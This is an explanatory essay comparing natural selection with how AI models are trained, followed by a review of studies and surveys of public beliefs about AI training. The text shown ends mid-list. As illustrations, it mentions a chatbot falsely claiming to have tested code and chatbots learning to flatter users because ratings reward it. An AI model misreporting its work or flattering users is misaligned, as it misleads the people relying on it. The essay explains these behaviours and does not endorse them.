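A process that only makes random changes and keeps the better results can still follow a slope. In the earlier example of gradient descent, the error for a number w is (w − 3)². This time, w starts at 0 again, but nobody calculates the slope. A parent with w = 0 has two offspring, one with w = 0.01 and an error of 8.94, the other with w = −0.01 and an error of 9.06. Only one becomes the next parent, and the probability that it is the one with the smaller error is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their errors. Here d is 0.12, so the probability is 53%.

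On average, w therefore moves by 0.01 × (0.53 − 0.47) = 0.0006. At w = 1.5, where the slope is half as steep, the better offspring survives 51.5% of the time and the average move is 0.0003. So the average move is proportional to the slope, as in gradient descent with a step size of 0.0001.

The result extends to genomes made of many numbers, under these conditions:

- A given genome always has the same fitness.
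- The genome has a fixed length, and its numbers can vary smoothly.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are extremely small.
- There is only one parent at a time, or each new mutation has spread to everyone or died out before the next one appears.
- Each offspring has one parent, so genes from different lines never mix.

Thorough mixing can replace the last two conditions. Many mutations can then spread at once, because each ends up alongside all the others and spreads or disappears according to its average effect. This version does not cover a population splitting into separate species.

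Real evolution does not fully meet any of these conditions, but some departures matter little. If mutations are more likely in some directions than in others, for instance, the average step tilts towards those directions but still tends to go downhill. It matters more when an organism's fitness depends on what other organisms are doing, because the slope then changes as the population does. The closest counterpart in machine learning is self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself.

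Critics have also objected to calling the two processes equivalent even when all the conditions hold, partly because the size of the step depends on how selection works. If the better offspring always survived, w would move in the right direction, but it would move by 0.01 at both w = 0 and w = 1.5, even though the slopes there differ.

Another objection concerns noise. In the example, w moves up or down by 0.01 each generation, but the average progress is only 0.0006, so progress takes about 280 generations to match the random wandering. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, is also noisy, because it calculates each slope from a small sample of the training examples. Its noise depends on how much the slope varies from example to example, whereas the noise from mutation spreads in every direction.

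These objections don't affect the main point that selection can follow a slope on average without anything calculating it. But they mean that a detailed result about gradient descent may not hold for evolution. Some results carry over for particular algorithms. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic show in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* that a class of computer algorithms based on a biological model of mutation is formally equivalent to stochastic gradient descent in certain settings.

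### Random mutations and calculated updates

Half of all small mutations are improvements, whether they change a single number or a billion weights. But with a billion weights, almost all of those improvements are very small, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to the best one. For mutations of a given size, the average progress in the example would shrink in proportion to the number of weights, to about a billionth of what it was. Gradient descent avoids this by working backwards through the model's calculation from the error at the end, which gives the slope for every weight at once. It can then usefully adjust a billion weights in one update, without waiting for a helpful random mutation.

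Reinforcement learning falls somewhere between the two. The model's answers are like mutations in that they vary partly at random and nobody knows in advance which will score well. But after the answers are scored, the algorithm calculates how to change the weights to make the better ones more likely.

Reinforcement learning depends on trying things out, so it shares a limitation with natural selection. Selection cannot make dark moths more common if there are none, and Rad and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a right answer that the model never gives. However, their analysis treats each question separately and sorts the answers into fixed kinds. A real network uses the same weights for many questions, so practice on easier problems can enable it to answer a harder one correctly.

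Pretraining, an earlier stage of training for language models, doesn't have this limitation. The model learns to predict the next word of existing text, and each update makes the word that came next more likely, whether or not the model would have produced it. If there are two possible words and the model gives the correct one a probability of 10%, one gradient step with η = ln 1.1 raises this to about 11.7%, compared with 10.9% under selection. The correct word's score also moves most when its probability is lowest, the reverse of what happens to rare actions under the plain policy gradient. Pretraining is therefore much less like natural selection than reinforcement learning is, and closer to copying from an example.

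### One network that changes

The mistaken idea that a moth species evolves because all its members gradually change is roughly right as a description of how a neural network changes in training. Each update can change all the weights of a single network a little, and the updated version replaces the previous one. Training therefore doesn't require a population of networks in which some survive and others don't.

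However, the network's possible answers do behave like a population. In the example with actions A and B, only the actions' shares change, not the actions themselves. Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model that makes this easy to see. They first trained it on transcripts from two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered questions labelled "Distribution: A" correctly and refused to answer those labelled "Distribution: B", while Bob did the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

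They then used reinforcement learning on questions with the A label only, rewarding correct answers and giving no reward for using either name. The model came to answer as Alice instead of Bob almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero because Alice refuses B questions. The model could still answer the B questions, which were identical to the A questions apart from the label.

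The researchers found the same pattern in several other models, the largest with 27 billion weights. The experiment shows that training can transform one network as a whole while the behaviours inside it change by selection. Because the researchers deliberately put the two characters in the models, it does not show how often ordinary models contain rival behaviours.

The transformational view is also right only about how the change is distributed, not what causes it. A network's weights do not change because the network needs them to, just as a woodpecker's beak does not grow longer because the bird needs a longer one.

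### Genes and weights

Genes largely determine a moth's colour, but they do not determine everything an animal will know. The human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to specify every connection in a brain, and people learn much of what they can do. A model's weights, by contrast, directly determine how likely it is to give each answer.

*Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), a question on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the usual comparison between the two is misleading. Natural selection shaped the structure of the brain and the rules by which it learns, whereas gradient descent is itself a learning rule, which engineers choose along with the network's structure. Gradient descent would then be better compared with learning in one animal's brain, and evolution with the engineers' choices. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this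 was basically correct, but that others, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, give learning during a lifetime a smaller role. The less an animal's behaviour depends on learning, the more its genes resemble a model's weights, so the usual comparison probably works better for a moth than for a person.

Weights and genes are also passed on differently. Children do not inherit the muscles their parents built through use, but when developers train an existing model further, the new version starts with everything the old one learned. Inheritance through use and disuse is therefore a fair description of how one version of a model leads to the next, even though it is a poor explanation of the giraffe's neck.

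### Selective breeding as a closer comparison

The comparison with natural selection also leaves out the developers, who choose what to reward and check the results, as breeders do. Corn breeders could see after each harvest whether they were getting what they wanted. They didn't need to know about genes, much as developers can train a model without knowing what most of its weights do.

Breeders also get results they did not intend. People who bred dogs for flat faces got dogs that have trouble breathing, because the changes to the skull also narrowed the airways. ChatGPT's goblins came about in a similar way, as a habit that tended to go with high scores. In both cases, selection acted on what people picked or scored, which was only part of what they cared about.

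Breeding is less like training in how changes come about. A breeder has to wait for a useful variant to appear and can only choose among whole plants or animals, whereas gradient descent adjusts each weight separately without any such wait. In this respect, training a model by reinforcement is more like teaching a dog with treats, which changes one animal a little after each attempt. But a dog's liking for treats is inborn, whereas developers can choose what to reward.

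So breeding is the better comparison for who sets the aim, and animal learning for how the updates work. The comparison with breeding becomes almost literal when developers train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best in tests, because they are selecting among whole networks.

### Whether natural selection maximises anything

Training is meant to improve a measure such as loss or reward. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether natural selection has such a measure too. The obvious candidate is average fitness, which rises in the moth example. A result that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher gives the size of the rise. In Frank's version, the increase in average relative fitness that comes directly from changing shares equals the variance in relative fitness. For the moths, this variance is 0.00088, and increasing the average survival rate of 50.5% by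 that proportion gives the 50.54% found earlier.

The result covers only the direct effect of the changing shares, with each type's fitness held constant. This effect can't lower average fitness, because a variance can't be negative. But each type's fitness often changes as the shares do, so selection can still make a population less fit. Suppose tall trees get more light than short ones but also shade their neighbours. If x is the share of tall trees, let the fitness of a short tree be 3 − 2x and that of a tall tree be 4 − 2x. Tall trees are always ahead by 1, so selection favours them until the whole forest is tall. Meanwhile, the average fitness, 3 − x, falls from 3 to 2.

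The replicator equation describes the trees and the moths equally well, so a population can follow it without improving. Hennes and colleagues show that in rock-paper-scissors, where each type beats one rival and loses to the other, the equation makes the shares of the three types cycle instead of settling.

The biologist Alan Grafen defends a claim about individuals instead of averages. His Formal Darwinism project sets out mathematical links between changes in gene frequencies and the behaviour of an individual that acts as if it were maximising its own fitness, including its effects on relatives. The trees fit this claim because growing tall is the best strategy for each tree whatever its neighbours do, even though they would all be better off if they all stayed short.

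The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2016 that neither Fisher's result nor Grafen's links establish a general principle that selection maximises fitness. He thought it more promising to look for principles that hold under stated conditions, then check whether those conditions applied when a particular trait evolved. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as if it had a goal from treating selection as if it were choosing among designs. He thinks it can be reasonable to talk about an organism's goal when its traits work together towards one end, but is more doubtful about describing selection as an agent.

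Under Birch's approach, selection on the moths is an optimization process with average survival as the measure, because each colour's survival rate stays the same as the colours' shares of the population change. Selection on the trees is not an optimization process if the measure is average fitness.

Gradient descent on a fixed set of examples can more reasonably be called an optimization process, because the error is defined in advance and the updates are calculated to reduce it. But an update can still increase the error. In the example with (w − 3)², a step size of 1.1 instead of 0.1 would move w from 0 to 6.6 and raise the error from 9 to almost 13, and each later step would raise it further.

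Reinforcement learning can also run into the same problem as the trees. To encourage variety, developers sometimes give an answer a bonus for differing from the others in its group. Suppose GRPO samples two answers, each worth 0.8 before any bonus, and the bonus triples their scores if they differ. Two different answers then score 2.4 each, and two identical ones score 0.8. Either way, both scores equal the group's average, so neither answer becomes more likely and the bonus has no effect. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to selection in small populations, where an individual can get ahead by harming its rivals. The paper proves that, for some rewards of this kind, GRPO's average update does not follow the slope of any single measure.

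They tested their analysis by training a model with nine billion weights to match the range of answers people gave to opinion questions. With two samples per question, GRPO made the model settle on the most popular answer, and its error against the human answers rose from 0.20 to 0.49. When they instead credited each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, the error fell to 0.08.

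## What the evolution research predicts about how people see training

The studies of natural selection didn't ask anyone about AI. Applying them to training takes an argument with three steps:

1. People misread natural selection for some reason, R.
2. R also applies to the training of AI models.
3. So people will misread training in a matching way.

Step 2 is the weak point, because psychologists disagree about what R is. The mistakes about moths could come from a tendency to explain things by their purpose, a belief that each species has an essence, or difficulty understanding emergent processes. These explanations don't apply equally well to AI models. They also predict different mistakes about training, so researchers could distinguish between them by studying which mistakes people make.

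### If people are drawn to purposes

A pull toward purposes should affect how people see chatbots at least as much as how they see moths, since chatbots produce sentences about what they would like to do. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it has tested some computer code when it hasn't. People could explain this in at least three ways:

- The company programmed it to sound reliable.
- It lied because it needed to please the user.
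- In training, answers that reported success tended to score higher, so the updates made such answers more common.

The explanation about the company attributes the purpose to the maker, and the one about pleasing the user attributes it to the model. Only the explanation about scores describes a process that could produce the false claim without anyone wanting it.

The first prediction is that when people explain how a model came to behave as it does, most will name something its maker intended or something the model wants, and few will mention what the training rewarded. This prediction would be weakened if most people described the training, or if they named purposes only for behaviour that the maker actually intended.

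People will probably explain a chatbot's behaviour by its maker's purposes more often than by the model's own wants. Lombrozo and Carey report Kelemen's finding that children tended to accept purposes for the same things that they thought someone had created, and people know that someone created chatbots. They will probably appeal to the model's own wants more often when the behaviour would embarrass a company, as lying would.

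The pull toward purpose-based explanations may be stronger in some settings than others. *Following Darwin's footsteps*, an evaluation of a classroom activity on natural selection, found unexpectedly few purpose-based answers among elementary school pupils. A survey about AI could also find few such answers, but that wouldn't show that people understand training.

Saying that a model lied to please the user isn't always a mistake. If the model has learned a goal of pleasing users, that goal may correctly explain the lie, but not how the model came to have it. Researchers should therefore ask how the model came to be like that, because "Why did it do that?" is likely to get an answer about goals.

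### Too much purpose and too little optimization

People can overestimate purpose and underestimate optimization at the same time. The designers have a goal before training, and the model may have learned one by the end. The training objective and a long series of updates come in between. Explaining the model's behaviour by either goal sounds complete, even though it leaves out the objective and the updates.

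Mistaken explanations of evolution have the same gap. Someone who says that Nature gave the woodpecker its beak, or that the woodpecker got its beak because it needed one, leaves out the birds that starved because their beaks were worse for finding food.

A question about an imaginary company could show who overlooks the training process. The company wants its chatbot to be honest, but trains it to give answers that users rate highly, and users rate flattery more highly than honesty. What will the chatbot learn to do? People who think only about the company's intention should say that it will be honest, while those who follow the process should say that it will flatter people. Anyone who thinks only about the chatbot's wants can't answer until they know what it wants. The question doesn't depend on whether people use words like "want" loosely, though some might answer correctly just because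 they know how salespeople on commission behave.

Overlooking the training process also affects how people explain bad behaviour. If they think a model can only do what its maker intended or what it wants itself, they will blame a harmful answer on a malicious company or a rebellious machine, and neither explanation would lead them to check what the reward was measuring.

### If people believe in species essences

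This explanation should apply least to AI training, because a language model isn't a species. The idea that everything changes together is wrong for moths but roughly right for a single network.

People might still think of a model as having one true character, and so be surprised by the model that Barzdukas and colleagues trained to answer sometimes as Alice and sometimes as Bob. But the theory was meant to explain beliefs about animals, and this prediction goes well beyond that.

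The second prediction is that, among people with similar general knowledge of science, those who misunderstand natural selection will understand training about as well as those who don't. A strong link between the two kinds of mistake would count against this. Finding no link would be weaker evidence for it, because a poor test of either topic could hide one.

### If people have trouble with emergent processes

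Chi's explanation doesn't depend on living things, so it should apply more easily to training. Geese form a V because each one looks for the place behind another bird where flying takes the least effort, but students often say that a leader shows the others where to go. They also often say that ants find food because the queen tells them where it is. The matching mistake about training is to imagine that engineers fix a bad answer by finding the part of the model responsible and rewriting it.

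*Individualistic and collective causal knowledge structures for understanding sequential and emergent processes* lists other expectations that people bring to directed processes, including that complicated behaviour must come from complicated rules. The basic rule of gradient descent fits on one line, but someone with this expectation would think that a chatbot that can write a sonnet and repair a spreadsheet must contain many instructions about sonnets and spreadsheets.

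People may also expect every step of a process to go in the same direction as the overall trend. In *Fostering Deep Understandings of Emergent Science Concepts*, Su (2023) asked undergraduates to judge the statement that grey fur becomes common in a population of mice because the number of grey mice rises slightly every year for 20 years. The statement is false because the number can fall in some years while the long-term trend is upward. Before any lessons, only 31% of one group and 8% of another rejected it. Someone who expected the same of training would think every update improves the model, but an update based on a few examples can make it worse on others.

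However, training is only partly like a flock of geese. They are alike in that no engineer gives each weight a job, and the same rule changes all the weights at once. They differ in that each goose responds only to its neighbours, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight to reduce the error of the whole model. A person who thinks that one aim guides all the changes is therefore right about the training objective, but wrong if they think that somebody decides what each change should be.

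The third prediction is that people will imagine someone directing the individual changes in training, especially people who invent leaders for geese or ants. This prediction would be weakened if people who believed in a lead goose still said that nobody chooses a model's weights.

### Experts and lessons

The experiments on hurried scientists suggest that education can hide intuitive mistakes without removing them. AI researchers may be no different.

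The fourth prediction is that researchers who explain training correctly when they have time will accept more false statements about purpose when rushed. One such statement might be "The model mentioned goblins in order to amuse its designers". The test would also need equally plausible false statements that don't mention purposes. If rushing raised errors equally on both kinds, this would count against the prediction.

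Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because a researcher who accepts "the model wants reward" may be using shorthand. Professional success also doesn't show that someone understands how training works. Chi points out that engineers can often manage by knowing which conditions produce which effects, without knowing the mechanism. A developer can know that rewarding short answers makes answers shorter and still have a poor understanding of what happens to the weights.

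Prediction 5 is that explaining how the updates work will improve people's understanding of training more than making them trust AI more or worry about it more would. Two results from research on teaching evolution suggest this. Barnes and colleagues found that acceptance of evolution did not predict learning, and storybooks that explain the mechanism of natural selection were successful when Emmons (2017) tested them with kindergartners and second graders.

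Neither study compared teaching the mechanism with changing attitudes. A better test would randomly assign some people to learn how training works and others to hear arguments for trusting or fearing AI. If both groups then explained training equally well, the prediction would be wrong. Other lessons, such as the German activities that taught students about their own intuitive thinking, might work better still without contradicting the prediction.

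### AI models do have makers

Nobody designed a wild moth, so it is wrong to explain its colour by a designer's wishes. The same kind of explanation is often right for a chatbot, because companies reward the behaviour they want and also give models written instructions. Someone who says a chatbot is polite because the company wanted it to be is probably right. They may also use "programmed" to mean anything a company does to shape its product, including training.

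This is a serious objection to treating answers about the maker's purpose as errors. Researchers can call such an answer wrong only when they know how the behaviour arose, so the best test would use unintended behaviour, such as ChatGPT's goblins.

Researchers could tell people that the reward happened to favour goblins, then ask whether ChatGPT mentioned them because OpenAI wanted it to. Lombrozo and Carey's participants seldom accepted a purpose for a feature they knew was an accident. If people also reject a purpose for the goblins, their usual answers about makers are probably sensible guesses about a manufactured product. If they still say that OpenAI or ChatGPT itself must have wanted goblins, a tendency to see purposes becomes a better explanation for those answers.

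The objection also limits how much the intuition matters in practice, because assuming that a product does what its maker intended works well as long as the training objective matches the designer's goal. The assumption fails when the two differ, which is also when a developer or regulator most needs to know what the training rewarded.

### People may simply not know

A simpler explanation for many of these mistakes is that most people have never learned how training works. They know that programmers write the rules for calculators and web browsers, so they assume that programmers write the rules for chatbots too. Someone could assume this without being especially drawn to explanations based on purpose or struggling to understand emergent processes.

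Chi's work suggests some ways to tell ignorance from a misconception, such as seeing how readily people answer. *Individualistic and collective causal knowledge structures* describes students who confidently explain emergent processes instead of saying they don't know. When an interviewer challenges them, they quickly offer another wrong explanation. But a confident answer about AI could come from knowing about other software, so confidence alone doesn't show that someone has a misconception.

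How people respond to correction is more informative. In Chi's comparison, mistakes about blood circulation were much easier to correct than mistakes about diffusion. If people stop imagining engineers who edit each answer after reading two paragraphs about gradient descent, they probably just lacked the information. If they read the paragraphs and then explain that engineers use gradient descent to put in the answers they want, they have a more stubborn misconception, like the ones about diffusion.

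The kind of mistake people make may also help show whether ignorance alone explains it. Experience with ordinary software explains why people would say that a chatbot was programmed to lie, but not why they would say that it needed to. Films about machines with desires could explain that, as could the chatbot's own use of "I want". The best evidence against mere ignorance would therefore be that, among people who know equally much about science and computers, those who explain evolution by need also tend to explain training by need.

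Correct answers need follow-up questions too. One of Chi's eighth-graders correctly said that oxygen enters the blood because there is more of it in the lungs. The student named the condition for diffusion but didn't explain what the molecules do. Similarly, someone could correctly say that a model "learned from data" while imagining a person who looks through the data and decides what the model should learn.

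### Moving from one process to another

The argument from evolution to AI depends on people thinking about different processes in the same way. The most direct test would be to compare how the same people explain natural selection and machine learning. In the closest experiments, researchers instead teach people about one process and test whether this helps them understand another.

Su did this with 50 undergraduates, who all explored simulations of natural selection. Some learned Darwin's principles, while the others learned Chi's general points about emergent processes, such as that no individual controls the pattern. On the harder questions about natural selection, scores rose from 2.5 to 5.6 out of 16 in the group that learned Chi's points, and from 2.5 to 3.7 in the other group. Su, Chi and Nagashima (2026), in *Applying the PAIR-C Framework to foster deep understanding and address misconceptions*,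 describe what appears to be the same trial and also report fewer misconceptions among students who learned Chi's points.

The lessons helped much less with other processes. Su asked students why geese fly in a V and how to stop fake news from spreading. On the questions students answered both before and after the lessons, the group that learned Chi's points went from 1.54 to 1.58 out of 6, and the other group stayed at 1.65. Neither group got significantly better even at explaining new cases of natural selection, such as how mosquitoes became resistant to an insecticide.

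One encouraging sign came from answers that put someone in control, such as a lead goose. Before the lessons, each group gave four of these. Afterwards, the students who had learned Darwin's principles gave nine and the others gave one. There were more questions the second time, which may explain the rise from four to nine, but not the difference between the groups, since both answered the same questions. The numbers are small, and Su noticed the pattern while scoring the answers, so it needs another test.

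Other attempts have also had mixed results. *Student Learning of Emergent Science Processes Using the PAIR-C Framework* (VanBibber, Lai and colleagues, 2020) compared 20 students who learned Chi's ideas with 17 who had ordinary lessons. The first group did better on diffusion, but not on natural selection or on two related topics that tested whether they could apply what they had learned.

Recognising an emergent process may be easier than explaining one. Xu (2015), in *Distinguishing Emergent and Sequential Processes by Learning Emergent Second-Order Features*, had undergraduates compare geese with planes flying in formation. Those who worked out how the geese differed, and then read the correct answers, became better at sorting new processes into emergent and planned than students who had studied only planned ones. The emergent processes included traffic jams and natural selection, and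 the planned ones included military parades and the building of a skyscraper.

Chinese middle school students did not show this benefit in Jun Gao's experiment in *Using Different Instructional Supports to Help Students Learn Emergent Processes*. Learning the general differences between direct and emergent processes helped them with diffusion, but not with sorting. They mentioned emergent features mostly when an example closely resembled the one in their lesson. They were younger than Xu's students and had different lessons, so it is hard to say why the results disagree.

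People may still think about these processes in similar ways, even if lessons about one transfer weakly to another. A student could imagine a leader for the geese and a programmer for the chatbot for the same reason, then learn that the geese have no leader and keep imagining the programmer. Weak transfer is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that biology lessons will teach people about AI than against the prediction that people will make similar mistakes about both.

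In *Promoting Transfer by Grounding Complex Systems Principles*, Goldstone and Wilensky (2008) acknowledge that students rarely apply an idea to a very different subject without help, but argue that good teaching can change this. One of their students, who had learned about feedback from a microphone too close to a loudspeaker, thought of it again when discussing how people buy products that others have already bought. In the experiments in *The transfer of abstract principles governing complex adaptive systems* (Goldstone and Sakamoto, 2003), people learned more about a second computer simulation when the first had followed the same principle, even if the subjects were very different.

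*Fostering general transfer with specific simulations* (Son and Goldstone, 2009) contains the example closest to AI. Students began with a simulation of ants looking for food. At each step, the computer picks a piece of food at random, and the nearest ant moves towards it quickly while the others move slowly. With suitable speeds, the ants spread out until each covers its own patch, though nobody assigned the patches. If all the ants move equally fast, they end up together in the middle.

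Students then explored a simulation based on a learning rule for neural networks. The computer picks a picture at random. The sensor that most resembles the picture changes a lot to match it, and the other sensors change a little. Over time, each sensor specialises in a group of similar pictures. The rule is the same as for the ants, except that it uses similarity instead of distance.

In earlier experiments that Son and Goldstone summarise, some students saw drawings of ants and others saw plain dots. Students who saw the drawings scored higher than the others on the ant quiz (39.8% against 33.8%) but lower on the sensor quiz (36.4% against 41.3%). The drawings seem to have made the first simulation easier to follow but its lesson harder to apply to anything other than ants. If this also holds for evolution, lifelike moths may help people learn about natural selection but prepare them less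 well to understand a neural network.

None of these experiments tests transfer from natural selection to machine learning. The sensor experiment comes closest, but the sensors' learning rule is neither gradient descent on a measured error nor reinforcement learning. The students also had the rule on a worksheet, so the quiz could not show whether they would otherwise have imagined someone deciding which pictures each sensor should learn.

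## What surveys and interviews show about how people think AI is made

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults how AI systems learn to write and what they do when asked a question. The data are weighted to represent the country and have a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. The answers bear on the prediction that people will imagine somebody directing the individual changes in training, although neither organisation was testing ideas from research on evolution. The education researcher Punya Mishra analysed the data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

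When asked what chatbots do, 86% of people correctly said that they write and answer questions with text. People did much worse when asked how chatbots learned to write and how they produce answers.

| How AI learned to write | % | What AI does when it answers | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| It read huge amounts of text | 39 | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45 |
| Programmers wrote down rules for writing | 33 | It guesses the next words from patterns it learned | 28 |
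| People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23 | It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21 |
| | | A person in the background writes each answer | 6 |

### Learning to write and answering a question

Training happens before anyone uses a chatbot, while answering happens each time someone uses it, so a person can be right about how AI learned and wrong about how it answers. At least 11% of adults must have been, since 39% chose reading as how AI learned and only 28% chose next-word prediction as how it answers. That is more than a quarter of those who were right about learning. Some of them may think that AI read a huge amount of text and now looks things up in it.

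On the question about learning, 56% chose an option in which people supplied either the rules or the answers by hand, as predicted. Not all of them were completely wrong. People do help train chatbots by comparing the chatbots' answers, so someone who had heard about that work might reasonably have picked the option with typed answers. The best option on the list is also incomplete, because it includes the material that AI learned from but leaves out the updates.

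The most common mistake about how chatbots answer is that they look the answer up in a database, a belief that involves neither a maker's intention nor a model's wants. People expect a database lookup from a search engine or a library catalogue. It is also a direct process in Chi's sense, because one part stores the answer and another fetches it. The belief is becoming less wrong, since many chatbots now search the web before they reply. The 6% who thought that a person writes each answer may just have misread the question or clicked carelessly, since about as many people said that chatbots mainly play video games (5%) or control robots (5%).

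College graduates and frequent chatbot users were more likely than others to know that AI learned from text. Among age groups, Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most likely to know this, while older people tended to choose the answer that AI follows programmers' rules. Mishra gives no percentages for these groups, so it is unclear how large the gaps are. The age difference could exist because older people have spent more of their lives with software that follows written rules, and younger people may also have heard more about AI at school or online.

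Using a chatbot doesn't seem to teach people how it answers. Among regular users, 27% chose next-word prediction and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. This isn't surprising, because a fluent reply looks the same on the screen whether a program composed it or found it. Users were also no more likely than non-users to know that "hallucination" is the usual word for AI making things up (49% of users and 52% of non-users knew). So frequent users may have done better on the question about learning because of their age, education or interest in technology, rather than anything they noticed while using a chatbot.

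Answers may also depend on what people picture when they hear "AI". For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults to name the first technology that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI or language models (6%). Only 3% named search engines. Someone who thinks first of *The Terminator* may have quite different ideas about where an AI system's behaviour comes from than someone who thinks of ChatGPT.

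Pew found that the share of Americans who say they have heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, but it did not ask them how companies make it. Other surveys tend to ask about AI's abilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, found that just under half of Americans could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive people. Someone could judge this correctly without knowing how a model might come to deceive people.

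### Explanations in people's own words

Few people mention training when they are asked an open question about how AI works. Dilling and Herrmann (2024), in *Using large language models to support pre-service teachers mathematical reasoning*, asked 129 trainee teachers at a German university how they thought ChatGPT works. Data from the internet was mentioned by 66, while 33 described something like a search engine and 18 described a database. Only 11 mentioned training, and 18 said they didn't understand how it works or were unsure about part of it. An answer could count in several categories. The true numbers may be higher, because the researchers counted an answer only when two raters agreed on it.

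Even the answers about training gave little detail. One trainee wrote that ChatGPT "is trained, by being fed with information", without saying what the information changes. Another 19 thought that ChatGPT learns from its conversations and improves with each one. None of the categories concerned what OpenAI wanted, but the question was about how ChatGPT works, not why it behaves as it does. The trainees had also just heard a short introduction to ChatGPT that included examples of its mistakes, so a group without that introduction might have known even less.

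Beginning programmers give some of the best evidence that people explain AI in terms of software they already know. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), students used a model that writes computer code and then explained how they thought it worked. Many gave detailed but wrong explanations. Most of those who offered examples described a program that looks up keywords, much like the dictionaries they had learned about in class, which are tables that store a value under each keyword. None of them said the model was conscious or acted for itself.

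This mistake is hard to attribute to a general tendency to see purposes in things, because it so closely resembles something the students had recently been taught. A lookup table also couldn't explain why the same request could produce different code each time, which the students found frustrating.

Adults who aren't studying programming often say that a chatbot is just code. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, asked 195 adults recruited online how much control chatbots have over what they do and how responsible they are for it. About 39% of the written explanations said that chatbots are only programs. "It only does what it is coded to do," one person wrote. About 31% pointed to people, as in "The humans behind the AI are responsible", and about 30% said that a chatbot is a machine without consciousness.

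Participants in the same study were also asked whether chatbots have things like intentions, desires and free will. About 66% of their explanations stressed what chatbots lack, and only 3% described them as humanlike. In one of the few exceptions, a participant wrote that AI "has a mind of its own". These answers fit the prediction that people will point to a model's makers more often than to its own wants. However, asking about responsibility practically prompts people to name whoever is in charge, and most participants already knew chatbots fairly well.

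### Why a chatbot flatters people

People are more likely to mention developers' motives when asked about a particular habit of an AI. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed what ChatGPT users wrote about its tendency to flatter them and agree with whatever they said. Many believed OpenAI chose this to keep people using the product. One called it "an intentional choice by the platform developers" and compared it to the features that keep people on social media.

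Other users attributed the flattery to training. One wrote that "human raters tend to assign higher ratings to responses that affirm their viewpoints", and that the model had learned to agree with people as a side effect. The research on evolution predicts that explanations of this kind will be rare. Another user said the habit came from the training text, which is the product of a society that likes to please. Some blamed themselves and their fellow users: "We all shape the behavior of ChatGPT through our interaction patterns with it."

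Only about 0.05% of the discussions pointed to training on human ratings. This gives the prediction less support than it seems to, because most discussions were about other matters, such as how the flattery made people feel or how to stop it. The study also doesn't report what percentage of discussions blamed the company, so we can't work out what share of the explanations mentioned training.

The users who blamed OpenAI also had reasons. One quoted what they said was part of an earlier system prompt, the instructions a company gives a chatbot before a conversation begins. The quoted part included instructions to "match the user's vibe" and keep the conversation natural. If the quotation is accurate, it is good evidence that OpenAI wanted the model to adapt to people. But the user assumed OpenAI also wanted the flattery, which could have been an unplanned result of the model trying to match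 people's mood.

The main theories in those discussions did not include ChatGPT flattering people for reasons of its own. But in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, people sometimes saw flattering or authoritative replies as the model's own attempts to persuade them, while others speculated about its technical design. Experience may affect which explanation people think of first. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp and colleagues on how people react to nonsensical replies. People with a computer science background or a lot of chatbot experience treated a strange reply as an error, whereas novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord, and some found this frightening.

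In Verasight's September 2025 survey of 353 US adults, *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, 37% said when asked directly that their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% said that it probably or definitely doesn't, and 16% weren't sure. With a sample this small, the ten-point gap between yes and no could be due to chance. The 37% is far more than the 3% who described chatbots as humanlike in the apology study. People may be readier to agree that an assistant has intentions than to bring up the idea themselves. Someone who believes that a model has intentions could hold any view about where they came from.

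### What children say

Before ChatGPT existed, children's ideas about AI came mostly from phones, games and films. For *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (Mertala and Fagerlund, 2023), 195 children answered open questions in spring 2021 about what AI means, how it works and why people use it. The most common misconception, found in 35 children's answers, was that AI is like a person. One child thought it could "have its own emotions and personalities", and another called it a species. Some answers drew on films or on Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

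Another 12 children described AI as a machine that people had filled with knowledge or intelligence in advance. One called it "a human-invented intelligence that is often given to robots", and another wrote that "AI is not learnt knowledge". These answers reflect a belief that the maker puts the abilities in. The remaining ten misconceptions had nothing to do with technology. Some of these children thought that artificial intelligence meant making quick decisions or pretending to know things. Mertala and Fagerlund suspect that the Finnish word for AI, *tekoäly*, partly explains these answers, because *teko* can mean "artificial" but also "an act". The Finnish word for a computer literally means "knowledge machine", which may also encourage the idea that the knowledge is already inside.

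In these answers, children described AI as humanlike nearly three times as often as they described its knowledge as pre-installed. This may not contradict the prediction that people will mention makers more often than the model's wants, because the questions didn't ask why an AI system had behaved in a certain way, and a child who says that AI is alive or can think hasn't yet used its wants to explain anything. Most of the children also seemed to lack information rather than hold a firm belief. The three misconceptions together account for fewer than a third of the children, 32 couldn't say what AI means or how it works, and only 18% rated their knowledge of AI as good.

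American children who took part in a later study had more to say about data. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning*, set up a booth at a university science event, where 106 children in grades 3 to 8 solved puzzles with coloured grids. To solve one, a child had to work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. Afterwards the children wrote down whether AI could solve the puzzles too, and how. The researchers sorted the answers into three kinds:

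- **Inherent** (34 children): AI can reason because of what it is. "Because they are robots," wrote one fourth grader.
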